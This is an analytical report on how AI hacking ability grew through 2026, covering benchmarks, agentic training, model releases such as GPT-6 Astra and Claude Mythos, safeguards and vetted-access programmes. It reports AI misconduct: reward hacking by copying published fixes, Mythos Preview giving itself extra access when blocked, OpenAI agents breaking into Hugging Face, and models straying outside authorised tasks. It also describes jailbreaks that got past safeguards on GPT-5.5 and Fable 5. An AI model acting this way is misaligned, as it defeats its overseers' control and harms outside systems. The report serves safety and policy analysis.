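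A model can also improve a great deal by learning to notice and repair its mistakes, even if it makes just as many as before. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time on the first try finishes 32 steps only 3% of the time if every mistake is fatal. If it notices and repairs two-thirds of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step is 96.7%, and it finishes 34% of the time. If it repairs five-sixths of them, it finishes 58% of the time. The 96.3% and 98.4% above are therefore best read as the chance of eventually getting past a step.

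Some evidence suggests that limited reliability held earlier models back. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex was strong on separate parts of an attack but could not carry out a whole one. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* attributes this to limited reliability in ordering and adapting techniques over a long run, rather than to missing techniques. *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, also from Irregular, reports that GPT-5.4, two versions later, completed some of the company's multi-stage scenarios. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to both build the parts of an attack and combine them into a complete one.

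Agentic training addresses this weakness because the reward depends on finishing the task. Xiaomi also withholds credit for faulty tool commands in otherwise successful attempts, so the model doesn't learn to repeat those commands.

### Larger token budgets

A model that can recover from mistakes needs enough tokens to do so. AISI allowed 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges, 40 times the cap in its time-horizon tests, and still expected a bigger budget to improve results. It also found that recent models benefited most from higher limits.

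In another study, AISI and Irregular ran older and newer models on security tasks with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. For example, AISI says a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or about five points per doubling. The average run at the highest budget cost around $10, and none cost more than $60.

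In Lyptus Research's study, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon more than tripled with five times the tokens, but the larger budget probably accounts for only part of that increase. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed. Some of these would have succeeded on a second try even with the old limit, and no successes could turn into failures to offset them because those tasks were not re-run.

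Without further training, a larger token budget raises the scores of old models as well as new ones, so it contributes to a jump only if new models use the extra tokens better. They seem to. AISI notes that until about November 2025, many models stopped improving early because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from errors. The ExploitGym results fit this, since Mythos Preview kept succeeding long after Opus 4.6 had stalled. Xiaomi's models also generally used more tokens per task as their scores rose during training. But scores rise only logarithmically with the budget, so each further gain of the same size takes twice as many tokens as the one before.

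### More training and more practice tasks

Documents from later in 2026 support Kourabi and Patel's January account of the growing use of reinforcement learning. Xiaomi calls it the central method for advancing large models, and spent $2.6 million on this stage for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. These are small sums for a large company, so money alone is unlikely to stop other developers from doing much more reinforcement learning. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek built a dedicated system to run practice environments, the simulated computers and tools a model trains on, and has used it for all its models from V3.2 to V4.1.

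In the section of its risk report on future models, Anthropic writes that capabilities "continue to improve rapidly" and that its safety measures must therefore improve faster than before. It considers what would follow if someone built a much more capable model with similar tendencies, but doesn't predict when that will happen or whether hacking ability will jump.

Developers might run short of good practice environments. Zhuo and colleagues say that an expert can take up to an hour to set up one competition challenge by hand. Their program took half a second on average, and 98% of its setups worked. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes building environments by hand as impractical at the scale required. DeepSeek uses AI agents to build them and an internal platform to check their quality.

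Automation makes it easier to produce many training environments than to make them good. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, warns that many environments are so simplified that agents learn strategies that fail on real systems. The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. The two models that produced practice runs for Zhuo and colleagues solved only 274 of the 658 challenges, even with hints from published solutions for some of them. As models improve, developers have to find harder tasks. Projects such as OSS-Fuzz supply plenty of real flaws, but realistic company networks are probably much harder to produce in bulk. Exploit development may therefore keep improving faster than the ability to carry out whole attacks.

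### Cheating the reward

A model in training sometimes finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. When Xiaomi's models had to fix a software bug, they sometimes looked up the published repair and copied it. The program then passed its tests, but the model had not worked out the repair. If this happens often, training scores rise without a gain in skill.

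Xiaomi removed leftover solutions from the environments, cut off access to outside copies, and had another AI agent look for ways to cheat until it found none. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, according to *MiMo-V2.6*, though this figure excludes any cheating the checks missed. Anthropic found and fixed many faulty environments before training Mythos Preview, but admits it didn't catch all of them in time and has not measured how well its screening works.

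Cheating wastes some training, but it has not stopped models from improving on outside tests with strict checks, such as ExploitBench. In security, cheating may even be useful practice, because a model that learns to get around the restrictions of its own test is learning something close to hacking. While monitoring training, Anthropic found cases in which Mythos Preview, when blocked, gave itself more access within its environment. Reward hacking therefore gives us good reason to distrust training scores but much less reason to expect the next model to be harmless.

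### Model size as a rival explanation

Mythos Preview may have improved so much at hacking mainly because it was a larger model with more pretraining. In that case, more agentic training on a model of the same size might produce a much smaller gain. Outsiders cannot check this, because they would need to compare versions of the model with the same pretraining and different amounts of reinforcement learning.

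AISI saw gains between two checkpoints of Mythos Preview and concluded that a notable jump does not always require a new model release. This is some evidence that training can produce a jump, but AISI didn't say what Anthropic had changed between the checkpoints, and ten attempts per range is a small sample.

Xiaomi published scores from before and after reinforcement learning, a comparison missing for Mythos Preview. Its Flash model has 310 billion parameters and its Pro model has 1.02 trillion. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Flash rose from 48.7 to 65.7 and Pro from 58.4 to 72.6. After this training, Flash scored 7.3 points higher than Pro had before it.

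Model size mattered more for building attacks than for triggering known flaws. Pro, the larger model, and Flash did equally well at triggering known flaws, the skill that Xiaomi had trained. But Pro scored three times as high as Flash on ExploitGym and almost twice as high on ExploitBench. The amount of pretraining data is unlikely to explain this. Flash had more in total, including images, video and audio (48 trillion tokens against 30 trillion), and the text-only stage was almost the same size for both (26 trillion for Flash and 27 trillion for Pro). Xiaomi spent almost three times as much on reinforcement learning for Pro as for Flash, although much of the difference may reflect the higher cost of running a larger model.

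The most likely explanation is that a larger model gets more out of the same practice, especially on the hardest tasks. If so, another jump would be most likely when a developer heavily trains a new, larger model, and less likely after one more round of training on an old one. In that case, a developer with less computing power could also copy the training method without getting the same results.

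### Attacks on defended networks

The networks in AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and a model trained and tested on such networks may do badly where people are watching for attacks. Defenders can remove much of the benefit of recovering from mistakes. The model in the earlier example gets 90% of steps right at the first try, repairs five-sixths of its mistakes and finishes 32 steps 58% of the time. If a quarter of its mistakes alert someone who ends the attack at once, it finishes only 29% of the time. Speed also matters, and Irregular found that GPT-5.4 did worse on tasks that required quick decisions.

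Developers could add defenders to the training. But in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out that even testing against active defenders is much more complex and expensive, and that the result depends on the defenders' skill. They still consider such tests necessary because AI agents have outgrown the simpler settings. A high score shows less when a test has no defenders, but that gives no reason to think that scores on the existing tests will stop rising.

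### Why growth is the safer forecast

A new jump would have to beat a trend that already includes a great deal of agentic training. AISI measured its doubling time of 4.7 months from the first reasoning models in late 2024, and developers have been expanding reinforcement learning since. If they keep adding training, practice tasks and tokens at the same pace, the most natural prediction is that hacking ability will stay on the trend. It would rise clearly above the trend only if developers sped up or a model crossed some threshold.

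Direct training on a skill starts to work once a model succeeds at it occasionally, and a model that gets past one hard step may suddenly complete a whole attack. Because of these thresholds, *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* may be right to predict sudden gains. But nobody outside an AI lab, and perhaps nobody inside one, can say in advance which release will cross a threshold. A model may also jump on one test and stay on trend on others, because it can learn to build browser attacks without getting better at moving through a network.

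The timing of releases makes single steps even harder to predict. Xiaomi's scores rose during training, with ups and downs between checkpoints, but its users saw only the difference between one finished model and the next. A developer that waits a year between releases will show a bigger step than one that waits two months, even if both improve at the same rate. A new release can also be worse than the previous one at a particular skill, as Opus 4.7 was on ExploitGym.

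The existing trend is therefore a better guess than another jump for any one company's next release. Whether another jump happens matters less to defenders over a year or more, because the time horizon already grows almost sixfold in a year on the existing trend.

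## Did the successor models jump again?

Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models after April 2026, providing a first test of the forecast that hacking ability would jump again. The early summer models matched Mythos Preview or improved on it modestly. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, was far better at hacking than OpenAI's previous model. But compared with the best model from any company, its gain was close to what five months of steady growth from Mythos Preview would have produced.

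Whether a successor looks like another jump depends heavily on where the comparison starts. On Epoch AI's index, the trend from before April would not have reached Mythos Preview's level until about November 2026. A model that only matched Mythos Preview in July would therefore be about four months ahead of that trend without improving on the best existing model. To count as another jump, a successor also has to exceed the level that the old doubling time predicts when growth is projected from Mythos Preview.

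### Modest gains in June and July

Anthropic's next model of the same class, Claude Mythos 5, appeared in June. The best comparison with Mythos Preview comes from CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack, and recover when a step fails. The reported average success rates are 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5.

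The arithmetic of long chains gives a rough idea of what steady growth would look like on such a test. Each time the failure rate per step halves, the chance of finishing a chain rises from P to about the square root of P. If the failure rate halves every D months, a success rate that starts at P₀ will after t months be:

P(t) = P₀^(2^(−t/D))

Starting from Mythos Preview's 29.2% and using AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the formula predicts about 40% two months later. Mythos 5 scored about three points lower. That difference means very little on ten scenarios, so Mythos 5 was roughly on the trend and not a second leap.

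Other results from June are less informative. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives scores on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, scored 85.6%. Xiaomi's models showed that a high CyberGym score does not necessarily mean a model can build attacks, so GPT-5.5-Cyber's roughly two-point lead over Mythos 5 is a poor guide to general hacking ability.

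GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of the summer, followed on 9 July. OpenAI reports that it completed AISI's 32-step network, The Last Ones, in 7 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 by AISI's later count (OpenAI uses the earlier figure of 2). Even the gap between 3 and 7 is not conclusive, because if Sol and GPT-5.5 were equally good, Sol would still lead by at least this much about one time in eleven.

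On CyScenarioBench, Sol averaged 27%, slightly below Mythos Preview. Both tests suggest that OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic's April model by July but had not surpassed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated Sol "High" in cybersecurity, the same rating OpenAI had given earlier models.

### The leap to GPT-6 Astra

Astra came eight weeks after Sol, and testers ran both models on the same tasks. The first two rows and the last row of the table below come from Irregular, and the rest come from OpenAI's own tests.

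| Test | What the model must do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | Break into real, current software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out a whole attack | 27% | 59% |
| ExploitBench with new flaws | Turn V8 flaws from June to August 2026 into attacks | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what a program does without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
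| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software that runs code, reads files or controls outgoing traffic | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Irregular's evasion tasks | Avoid detection | 51% | 52% |

FrontierCyber is the most realistic test in the table. Irregular gives the model a goal without planting a weakness or preparing an attack route, so the model may have to find a flaw before it can exploit one. Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database. This is better evidence of progress in vulnerability discovery than anything available for Mythos Preview in the spring.

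Irregular sorts the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, and neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven Elite challenges. The predictions seem unreliable, since Astra did better on Hard than on Medium and Sol did slightly better on Hard (17%) than on Easy (14%). The seven Elite failures are therefore weak evidence about the limits of Astra's ability.

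Astra received the maximum score on the original ExploitBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated, because the model's training data probably included some of the old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built the version with newer flaws, all of which became public after Astra's training data ended. The system card shows the results only as a chart, and the percentages in the table come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memory cannot explain Astra's improvement on these newer flaws, which was proportionally larger than its improvement on most of the other tests.

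Larger token budgets cannot explain the jump either. On SRE-Bench, where a model had four tries at each program, Astra solved nearly everything using about a quarter as many tokens as Sol. Irregular estimated that each of Astra's successes cost about a third as much as Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

Astra's evasion score barely changed. This matters for the objection that AISI's networks have no defenders, because an attacker on a defended network has to avoid detection as well as break in. Astra's gains in finding flaws, building attacks and combining steps may therefore exaggerate how much more it could do against a company with a good security team. But the evasion score is an average over a few short tasks, so it is only weak evidence about a long attack.

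### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for dangerous abilities, "Critical" is the level above "High". A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

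In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it confirmed the rating at release. The main evidence was a set of trials on widely used, well-protected software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools. They watched the trials for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra could split the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

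In the first trial, Astra broke out of a browser's protections and ran its own code after 29 hours. The experts then realised that their build lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted its attack to that version in another 12 hours. In the second trial, Astra used a flaw it had found itself to raise its privileges on a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI set Astra different targets and let dozens of copies work for many hours. But the two findings show that the rating depends partly on judgement. OpenAI's definition requires success on "many" critical systems, but OpenAI describes success in detail on only one browser and one operating system, and outsiders cannot check how it decided that the definition was met.

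The rating is also poor evidence of a jump. Models that improve at a steady rate will eventually cross any fixed threshold, and the release that crosses it need not be a larger step than the one before. Astra was the first model rated Critical because it could do more than Sol on well-protected software, but the size of that improvement has to be measured from the test scores.

### Specialised versions

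OpenAI also released versions of its models with extra training for security work. Their scores can look like jumps when listed next to general models' scores. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber, which is based on Astra, on 5 November. Only vetted defenders got access to either model.

The most common basis for comparison is ExploitGym, on which Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws, or 17.5%. According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%, Astra 42.4% and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%. These three scores come from OpenAI's own tests, which cap the number of tokens, whereas the original study allowed two hours per flaw. OpenAI also uses a revised benchmark of 869 flaws, in which the model has no internet access and cannot install extra software.

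Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of the flaws. If every one of those attempts had eventually succeeded, its score would have risen from 17.5% to about 41%, slightly below Astra's 42.4%. That assumption is far too generous, so the time limit alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference. It could still explain a good part of it, and the other changes to the test add more uncertainty.

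Another pair of scores shows how much the set-up matters. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% in June, according to Neowin. In August, OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed it on the same benchmark (Help Net Security, *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often*, 2026). Yet the November comparison lists GPT-5.6-Cyber at 32.1%. OpenAI had probably made the test harder by then, so only scores from the same round of testing should be compared.

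Within the November round, GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra by about 6 points, and Astra beat the older specialised model by about 10. The new generation therefore gained more over the old one, even without specialised training, than it gained from that training. Scores may also be near their maximum, because Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the flaws they tested may be impossible to exploit. If 60 to 70% are exploitable, a range around the 65% that Epoch AI assumed, GPT-6 Cyber has already succeeded on 69 to 81% of those. Even a far better successor could then gain only about 12 to 22 points.

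Part of a specialised model's advantage is that it refuses less often. GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95% of a set of security requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard model with its guardrails. But fewer refusals do not explain all of GPT-6 Cyber's lead. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that it also did better than Astra on tasks that Astra did not refuse.

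The Hacker News (2026) reports that the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general-purpose Sol when it had to search a whole codebase for flaws, prove they were real and write them up. OpenAI attributed this to the model's shorter, less detailed reports.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber built working attacks for 948 known flaws in the Linux kernel, while Sol managed 166 with the same harness. This nearly sixfold increase, OpenAI's most striking figure for the model, reflects both a new generation and specialised training, and perhaps fewer refusals. Both counts come from OpenAI alone. A score for Astra on the same flaws would be needed to separate general progress from the effect of specialisation.

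The Firefox result is better evidence about vulnerability discovery. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as highly severe, after several generations of leading models had already searched the code. Mozilla confirmed the flaws and fixed many of them. In the spring, the first Mythos Preview scan of curl had produced one accepted vulnerability. The difference may reflect a jump in ability, but Firefox is a much larger program than curl, and nobody has reported how many flaws Sol or Astra would have found in Firefox with the same effort.

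### The old pace from a higher level

CyScenarioBench is the only one of these tests with reported scores for both Mythos models, Sol and Astra. The last column of the table applies the steady-growth formula, starting from Mythos Preview with AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Average success rate | Rate predicted by steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 29.2% | Starting point |
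| Mythos 5 | June | 36.7% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 27% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 59% | 55% |

If Sol is the starting point instead, the formula predicts only 37% for September, so Astra's 59% looks like about six months of growth in two, which would count as a capability jump. But Sol was well behind the best model when it came out, so part of Astra's gain was OpenAI catching up. From Mythos Preview to Astra, progress was only slightly faster than the old trend, with an implied doubling time of about 4 months.

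This calculation is rough because the Anthropic and OpenAI scores come from separate evaluations, which may have used different token budgets. The formula also describes a single chain of steps, whereas CyScenarioBench averages ten scenarios of varying difficulty. Steady growth raises such an average more slowly than the formula predicts, so Astra may be further above the trend than the table suggests. Irregular compared Astra only with Sol, so the series omits Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If either scored higher than its date predicts, the trend for the whole field would look different.

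An earlier pair of OpenAI models shows that scores can jump between releases while the overall trend stays steady. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. By the same arithmetic, that is more than ten months of growth in three months. Both models date from the period for which AISI measured its 4.7-month doubling time, and the field's trend remained much slower than this one step.

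Independent measurements have not settled whether the April jump began a faster trend, a question AISI left open in May. AISI's study of Astra, published on 28 September, found that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This finding is about how the model tends to behave, so it cannot show how fast hacking ability is growing.

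The forecast of another jump was therefore right for OpenAI's models but unproven for the field. Hacking ability stayed above the old trend line after Mythos Preview, whereas it would have fallen back if the April result had been a fluke. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old line in April, as Epoch AI estimated, Astra was about eight months ahead in September. Such a small change over five months fits a single upward shift followed by growth at the old pace better than a series of jumps.

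### Pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their work during 2026, mainly because their own models had behaved dangerously. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of the reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and delayed the model's release. Astra still came out less than a month after OpenAI announced the delay.

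Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after further incidents. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests. The Insider reported that OpenAI resumed training in October with stronger protections and without internet access for the models. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November.

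A short pause has little effect on a forecast based on the trend. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, losing two weeks lowers the horizon expected on a given date by about 7%, and losing a month lowers it by about 14%. Both are much smaller than the measurement uncertainty. The effect may be even smaller, because researchers can build new practice tasks and improve their methods while a training run is on hold.

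Repeated pauses would matter more. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used the same skills that hacking tests measure, so better models may cause more incidents and therefore more pauses. That would slow growth, but we can't predict the slowdown from the older data because most of the models in it could not have done this kind of damage. OpenAI's decision to train without internet access could also make practice tasks less realistic, although many hacking exercises don't need a connection.

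The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also makes the trend harder to measure, because estimates rely mostly on models that developers release or give to outside testers. If developers hold back their most capable models for safety reasons, public scores will flatten even while ability keeps growing inside the companies. A low score for the next release would then be weaker evidence against another jump than it would have been in April, when AISI could test Mythos Preview even though the public could not use it.

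## Do other leading developers release comparable models?

OpenAI made a comparable model, GPT-5.5, available to everyone by mid-May 2026, at most six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's individual hacking tasks, and by July OpenAI had a public model that was also about as good at carrying out whole attacks. Unrestricted access to these abilities spread more slowly because both companies offered their most permissive models only to vetted customers.

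### Thirty weeks of releases

The table counts weeks from 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weeks later | Compared with Mythos Preview | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By mid-May | GPT-5.5 | 6 at most | Level on AISI's expert tasks, well behind on ExploitBench | The public, with safeguards |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | 9 | Slightly ahead on CyScenarioBench | Some Glasswing members |
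| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 9 | Same underlying model as Mythos 5 | The public, with safeguards; suspended from 12 June to 1 July |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | About level on CyScenarioBench and AISI's 32-step network | About 20 companies, then the public from 9 July, with safeguards |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 18 | Ahead of Sol on OpenAI's version of ExploitGym | Vetted defenders |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 21 | Twice the score on CyScenarioBench | Selected customers, then the public, with safeguards |
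| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | 30 | Ahead of Astra on OpenAI's version of ExploitGym | A small group of vetted defenders |

OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview sooner on some hacking tasks than on others. GPT-5.5 was a good substitute on short, separate tasks, but Mythos Preview was far better at building browser attacks. OpenAI's first model with a clear lead on whole attacks was Astra, after 21 weeks. That is still sooner than the 6 to 18 months that Logan Graham of Anthropic predicted in April for other companies.

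OpenAI is very unlikely to have built GPT-5.5 by copying Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview in April, and Axios reported at the time that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model. The two companies were evidently developing the same abilities in parallel, so withholding Mythos Preview could not have delayed GPT-5.5 much.

The forecast that "others" would follow came true quickly for OpenAI but remains open for the other large American developers, for which there is much less evidence. The test results that put OpenAI level with Anthropic do not establish the same for Google, Meta or xAI. Google had access to Mythos Preview as a launch member of Glasswing, and Just Security expected Google to develop similar abilities. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, Google DeepMind,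 Microsoft and xAI had agreed by early June to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examine new models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made a similar agreement in 2024. These agreements let the government find out what a model can do, but they do not commit the developer to withhold anything.

### The release and suspension of Fable 5

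Anthropic itself also released a Mythos-class model to the public, Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 relies mainly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of harmful hacking. When a classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

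Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, such as some ordinary debugging, so that a user who gets slightly past the boundary still can't get anything dangerous. The company accepted the annoyance to users because it wanted to sell the model's other abilities widely.

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a prompting method that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

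The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Mythos 5 had already returned on 26 June for a set of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

Anthropic maintained that the bypass had exposed no unusual capability. In its own tests, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but causes more false alarms.

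If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension took very little away from attackers. The order applied only to Anthropic's two newest models, and anyone could have found the flaws in the Amazon report with a competitor's product. But Glasswing members did lose access to Mythos 5, at least until 26 June.

### Having a capability and selling it

A developer can build a model that matches Mythos Preview's hacking ability but sell the public a version with safeguards that block attacks. How much this limits the spread of that ability depends on how well the safeguards work.

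GPT-5.5's safeguards failed an early test. The Decoder reports that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a technique that got the model to comply with every malicious hacking request OpenAI had provided for the test. It also worked when the model was acting over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. For at least a few weeks, a skilled team could probably have used GPT-5.5 for attacks, although the model would have refused a casual user's malicious requests.

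Fable 5 seems to have been harder to misuse. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it, and that CAISI's testers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. But it conceded that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

OpenAI has measured how much its safeguards and vetting restrict ordinary users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced hacking requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login, that each version carried out:

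| Version | Requests carried out |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for vetted defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber have similar skills, and Sol did better on ExploitBench. But without a jailbreak, members of the public using Sol could use almost none of its ability to build attacks. The test is OpenAI's own and counts responses to plain requests, so it does not show how much of that ability a determined user could extract.

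### Glasswing and Daybreak

When they started their vetted-access programmes, Anthropic picked the members of Glasswing itself, whereas OpenAI invited applications. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”* describes three levels of access to GPT-5.5: the standard version, a version with looser safeguards for verified defensive work under the Trusted Access programme, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems.

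In August, OpenAI introduced two levels of vetted access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as Sol without the filters that screen security requests for the public. OpenAI recommends it for reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking fixes. Even without the filters, Sol refuses the most dangerous requests, which explains the 2.0% in the table. Daybreak Red offers the specialised models to people whose work includes building attacks.

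Individuals as well as organisations can apply for both levels. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use and makes them sign legal statements about what they will do. Since 1 September, it has also required individual users to log in with a physical security key, which makes stolen passwords much less useful.

An open programme helps more defenders, including the independent researchers Glasswing left out. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA. More users also mean more accounts that an attacker could steal or a dishonest customer could misuse. Limiting membership doesn't always prevent unauthorised access, since one group reached Mythos Preview through an Anthropic vendor.

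The programmes have since become more alike. OpenAI gave its strongest model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a few Daybreak Red customers first and planned to admit the rest over the following weeks. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among the early users, and the last two were also launch members of Glasswing. Anthropic widened access in October by opening its own verification programme to security professionals.

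OpenAI also tightened the conditions for using GPT-6 Cyber. By default, customers who connect their own software to the model must do so from approved networks, and OpenAI limits requests that could seriously harm essential services. It has set up a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential-service providers with little money. Anthropic first committed a tenth of that to Glasswing in usage credits.

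Some security researchers still complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

### Why one refusal has little effect

Suppose that n rivals can each build a model as capable as the withheld one, and that each holds it back with probability q. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one releases it is:

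P = 1 − qⁿ

If five rivals each independently hold back with 80% probability, the chance that at least one releases a comparable model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. "Release" here means offering the dangerous abilities to anyone who wants them, which is what withholding a model is meant to prevent.

| Chance that each rival holds back | One rival | Three rivals | Five rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 49% | 67% |
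| 90% | 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 23% |

The first developer's refusal to release a model keeps the capability from the public only if every rival also refuses. If each of five rivals independently has an 80% chance of refusing, all five refuse 33% of the time. Otherwise, the first developer's refusal can delay public access but not prevent it.

Withholding a model helps most when few other developers have the capability. In April 2026 there may have been only one close rival. That number grows as more developers catch up, and each must decide again with every new model. If five rivals each make two independent decisions, with an 80% chance of withholding each time, the chance of at least one release rises to 89%.

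### When one decision affects another

Real developers do not decide independently. They read the same test results, watch each other and answer to some of the same governments. Suppose that half the time all five rivals follow a common decision, for example because they all comply with the same government request, and that this decision is to hold back in 80% of cases. The other half of the time they decide separately. Each rival still holds back 80% of the time overall, but the chance of at least one release falls to:

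0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 67% = 44%

If five rivals always make the same decision, the chance that at least one releases a comparable model is only 20%. But if that shared decision is wrong, they all make the same mistake. All five would release in that 20% of cases, compared with about one case in 3,000 if they decided independently.

Withholding a model may also change how likely each rival is to hold back, and that effect can matter more than keeping the one model from the public. If Anthropic's example raised each rival's chance of holding back from 80% to 95%, the chance that at least one of the five would release a comparable model would fall from 67% to 23%. If rivals instead saw a gap in the market and each one's chance of holding back dropped to 70%, the chance of a release would rise to 83%.

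Developers have a commercial incentive to release their models, because a model they don't sell earns nothing and customers who can't get it may go to a competitor. Hacking ability also seems to come with coding ability, which is what most customers pay for, so a developer that withholds the whole model to keep it from hackers loses sales to those customers too. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "bad news" that GPT-5.6 would start as a limited preview. He promised general availability as fast as possible.

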